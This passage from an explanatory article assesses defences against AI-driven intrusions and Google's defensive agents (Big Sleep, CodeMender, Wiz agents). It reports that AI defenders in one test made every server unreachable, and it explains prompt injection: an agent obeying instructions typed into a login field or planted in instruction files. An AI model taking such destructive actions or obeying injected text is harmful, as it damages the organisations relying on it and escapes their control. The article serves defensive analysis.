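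Kevin Townsend, who wrote that article, doubts that such measures will change much. Townsend expects attackers to "move, adapt and carry on", and points out that new software brings new flaws as fast as companies fix the old ones. That is probably right about attackers as a whole, but a group that loses its account in the middle of a project can still be delayed for days or have to finish the work with a weaker model.

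Ronald Lewis is head of cybersecurity governance at Black Duck, which sells tools for checking software. He told ITPro that the risks are "evolving faster than many organizations can quantify, measure, and govern", because security teams now have to protect AI models, agents, prompts and data as well as ordinary applications.

Governance here means deciding who may use a system, what it may do and who answers for it. Suppose a travel agency's marketing department connects an AI assistant to the customer database to write birthday emails. If the IT department doesn't know about the assistant, nobody will limit what it can read, or cancel its key when the employee who set it up leaves. Lewis doesn't quantify how far behind companies are. But a company can't protect an assistant it doesn't know it has, so listing its AI assistants is a sensible first step.

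### What would have interrupted the six-hour theft

Google hasn't said what protections the victim of the six-hour theft had. Suppose, as before, that the agents collected 3,000 credentials at a steady 500 an hour.

eSecurity Planet recommends least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires. If the intruder got in with a stolen key, and the key could only read a folder of product photographs, the intruder could not have used it to start machines or run programs. The agents would have had nowhere to run. This is probably the best of the measures because it works even when nobody notices the intruder, though it fails if the stolen key belongs to an administrator.

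The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to use short-lived credentials, which would have helped the third parties most. If every stolen key had been valid for one hour from issue, and the agents had taken each at a random point in that hour, only about 250 of the 3,000 would still have worked at the end of the six hours. The agents could have got around this by using each key as soon as they found it. An intruder who stays on a machine can also keep collecting fresh keys.

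Expiry would have been less help to the organisation whose cloud the intruder used, because a running program doesn't normally stop when the key used to start it expires.

An alert on unusual computing use could have exposed the agents while they were working. A sudden rise in outgoing connections would have been a better sign, because scanning takes little processing power and the chatbot's model may have run on its provider's machines. The company would also have needed a good alarm system, since a basic commercial one flagged nothing in AISI's cloud exercise.

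Computing alerts are more useful against thieves who run AI models at a victim's expense. Matthews reports that some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 a day. At $100,000 a day, a victim who used an alert to stop the theft after an hour would owe about $4,200.

An alert does little good until someone or something acts on it. Automatic revocation withdraws a suspicious account's access and shuts down the machines that account started, without waiting for a person. If this had happened 20 minutes into the theft, the agents would have had about 170 credentials, compared with nearly 2,200 if an analyst had responded to the same alert four hours later.

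The drawback is false alarms. A bakery could lose its website on the busiest day before Christmas because a surge of orders looked like an attack. The bakery could reduce this risk by letting the software block new machines and new keys automatically, and having a person decide whether to shut down anything customers are using.

Reviewing agents' instruction files would probably have helped least. The files belonged to the intruder, who had no reason to submit them for review and may have kept them on another computer. If they were on the organisation's machines, defenders could have found them by searching for such files in places where no employee used an agent. But many malware scanners would not have flagged them, because they were plain text.

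Review is much more useful for files that a company's own assistants read, such as the ones DUSTMAKER planted. Google's May tracker describes this kind of review on the public marketplace for OpenClaw, the free agent program. The file-checking service VirusTotal automatically analyses every "skill" published there, and the marketplace then approves it, adds a warning or blocks it. A company could similarly require a person to approve any new instruction file before an assistant can open it.

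### Big Sleep, CodeMender and AI Threat Defense

In November, Hultquist went beyond these measures and said defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense" or fall behind, The Hill reports. That means using AI agents to look for flaws, write fixes and respond to intrusions. Google has several such agents.

| Agent | What it does | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Searches software for unknown flaws | In use, with some findings public |
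| CodeMender | Writes and tests fixes for flaws | Experimental |
| Wiz's Red Agent | Attacks a company's own systems to see which flaws an intruder could use | Part of AI Threat Defense |
| Wiz's Green Agent | Traces a flaw to the code and the developer responsible | Part of AI Threat Defense |
| Threat Hunting agent | Looks for signs of attacks that ordinary defences miss | Preview |

The last of these comes from CRN's *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026* (2026). Google AI Threat Defense is a commercial product that combines the Wiz agents and CodeMender with Gemini, other companies' models and Mandiant's advice.

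Suppose a ferry company's website lets passengers see each other's bookings by changing a number in the address bar. Wiz lists the website as reachable by anyone on the internet, and the Red Agent confirms that the flaw can be exploited. Google Cloud's *AI Threat Defense*, a promotional e-book, describes the next steps. The Green Agent finds the faulty code and the developer who maintains it. CodeMender writes a fix and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. The developer then reviews the fix and clicks to install it.

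The part that writes fixes would not have helped in the six-hour theft if the intruder had logged in with a stolen key, because there would have been no faulty code to fix. Wiz might have helped by showing that the key gave access to too much.

It would also have done little for the French websites on exploit_agent's server if they were running other people's plugins, because a plugin's maker has to publish the fix and each website's owner has to install it. Writing fixes faster could even help a system like exploit_agent, which learns about flaws from published patches. If defenders' agents double the number of patches and owners install them no faster, attackers will have twice as many to study while the old versions are still online.

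### Published results

The best-known result came in July 2025, when Google announced that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a small database program built into many phones and browsers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that only attackers had known about the flaw and that they were about to use it. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly prevented a live cyberattack.

Big Sleep found the flaw using GTIG's intelligence about what attackers were planning. Google's May 2026 tracker describes what appears to be the same case more modestly, saying that Big Sleep "assisted in finding" the flaw. The result is still impressive, because knowing that somebody has a secret way into a program does not show which lines of code are wrong.

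Outsiders can check some of Big Sleep's other work. Google's *A summer of security* says that a public issue tracker lists every flaw found by Big Sleep that Google has disclosed. But a list of successes doesn't include false alarms or show what human researchers could have found for the same money.

There is much less evidence for the commercial product. *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (deSouza, 2026) sets the goal of cutting repair times "from weeks to minutes" but gives no customer repair times, false alarm rate or count of attacks stopped. Its only performance figure, 10 million spam emails blocked every minute, describes Google's older defences. The post also says that customers "will be testing CodeMender", which Google had called experimental earlier the same month.

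Writing the fix may not be the slowest part of a repair. Suppose a company takes 30 days to repair a flaw: two to write the fix, eight to test it with other software and 20 to wait for a night when it can switch the system off. If CodeMender writes the fix in ten minutes, the repair still takes 28 days. The product's automatic tests might shorten the eight days of testing, but the company would have to change its habits to shorten the 20-day wait.

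### The danger of giving defenders' agents wide access

A defensive agent may need to read and change a company's code and security settings. An intruder who takes control of the agent gets all of that access at once.

This has already happened with security tools that were not agents. TeamPCP stole keys from build systems through projects connected with the security products Trivy and Checkmarx. Google's May tracker lists "rogue actions" among the known risks of AI. In these, attackers exploit an AI system's high level of access to run commands or steal credentials.

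Like the coding assistants that DUSTMAKER targets, a defensive agent may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. An attacker who knows that an agent reads every failed login could type an instruction into the username box. Townsend says more generally that AI defences give attackers more to attack.

A company can limit the damage by splitting the work between two agents. The first reads untrusted text but can't change anything, and it passes a short report in a fixed format to the second, which can act. The second agent never sees the attacker's words. This makes an attack harder but still possible, because a false report could lead to a bad decision.

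Agents can also do damage without an attacker's help. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the AI defenders made every server unreachable.

Human approval is the usual safeguard, and deSouza describes Google's product as offering "autonomy under human supervision". How closely a person supervises depends on the workload. A developer can properly read three fixes a week, but will probably start approving them without reading if 80 arrive each day.

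Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, says in an article by Salesforce that Expel's agents do as much of each investigation as possible and that automation handles actions such as resetting identity verification on a laptop, but that "we want humans reviewing some of the AI work". As with the FBI's advice on payments, people should stay in charge of steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting data.

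### Google's interest in agentic defence

Google has a large financial stake in this advice. It closed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz about two months before AI Threat Defense launched, according to Security Boulevard's *Google’s Defense Platform Leans on AI to Protect Against Fountier AI Threats* (2026). In the launch post, deSouza, who runs Google's security products, wrote that managing software flaws at human speed was "no longer a viable strategy".

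That was on 27 May, more than three months before Google reported the six-hour theft and almost six months before it described exploit_agent. Google was therefore selling the remedy before it published its best evidence of the problem, though it may already have known about the theft, which took place that spring.

Google's research and products are also becoming harder to separate. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google has begun adding its threat intelligence to Wiz and aims to include more from its incident response work. This could help Wiz's customers a great deal, and it gives Google another reason to publicise its investigators' findings.

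Agents also cost money to run, and Google tells security chiefs to control the computing costs of agent-run security. In the same newsletter, it advertises a study that found a 268% return over three years from Mandiant's consultants, not from AI agents.

Hultquist may well be right that defenders will need agents, since people can't keep up with attacks that finish in minutes. That would be an argument for defensive agents in general, including free ones, and not for Google's in particular. A company considering buying one could run it for a month with read-only access and count the real problems it finds that staff had missed.
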